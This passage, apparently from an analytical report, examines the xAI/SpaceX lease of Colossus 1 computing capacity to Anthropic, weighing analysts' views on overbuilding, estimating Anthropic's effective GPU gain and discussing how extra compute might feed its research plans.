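Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". But Network World's *xAI-Anthropic deal signals the rise of AI compute as a standalone business* (2026) quotes several analysts who warned against treating the lease as a sign of overbuilding. One of them, Shay Boloor of Futurum, argued that developers have to build ahead of demand because their needs don't grow smoothly. He may be right about the industry, but later reports that Colossus 1 was less than half used support Rolfes.

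Anthropic's gain can only be estimated. If it gets 40% of the theoretical output from the first 325,000 GPUs, a level that most developers reportedly struggle to exceed, those chips would do about 3.6 times as much useful work as at the 11% that xAI reportedly managed in the spring. That would be equivalent to adding about 235,000 GPUs running at 40%. The true gain is probably smaller. Anthropic has not published its own figure, and SpaceX might have learned to use the chips better.

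The later leases, by contrast, cover many chips that had never stood idle. SpaceX could have trained Grok on these chips instead of renting them out. Because chips were scarce, Nvidia would probably have sold them to someone else if SpaceX had not bought them. Leasing them changes which developers move faster, but it may add little to the industry's total computing power.

Better access to chips also does not directly produce better models. Anthropic said in May that it would use Colossus 1 to serve subscribers, and it raised some developers' limits on its Opus models by up to 1,500%. This makes existing models more available, and it can still speed up research indirectly by freeing other chips for training and bringing in money to pay for more.

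Anthropic has a strong reason to put any freed chips into research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's central plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the plan works, extra computing power in 2026 could affect Anthropic's 2027 models more than the ones it was selling when it signed the lease.
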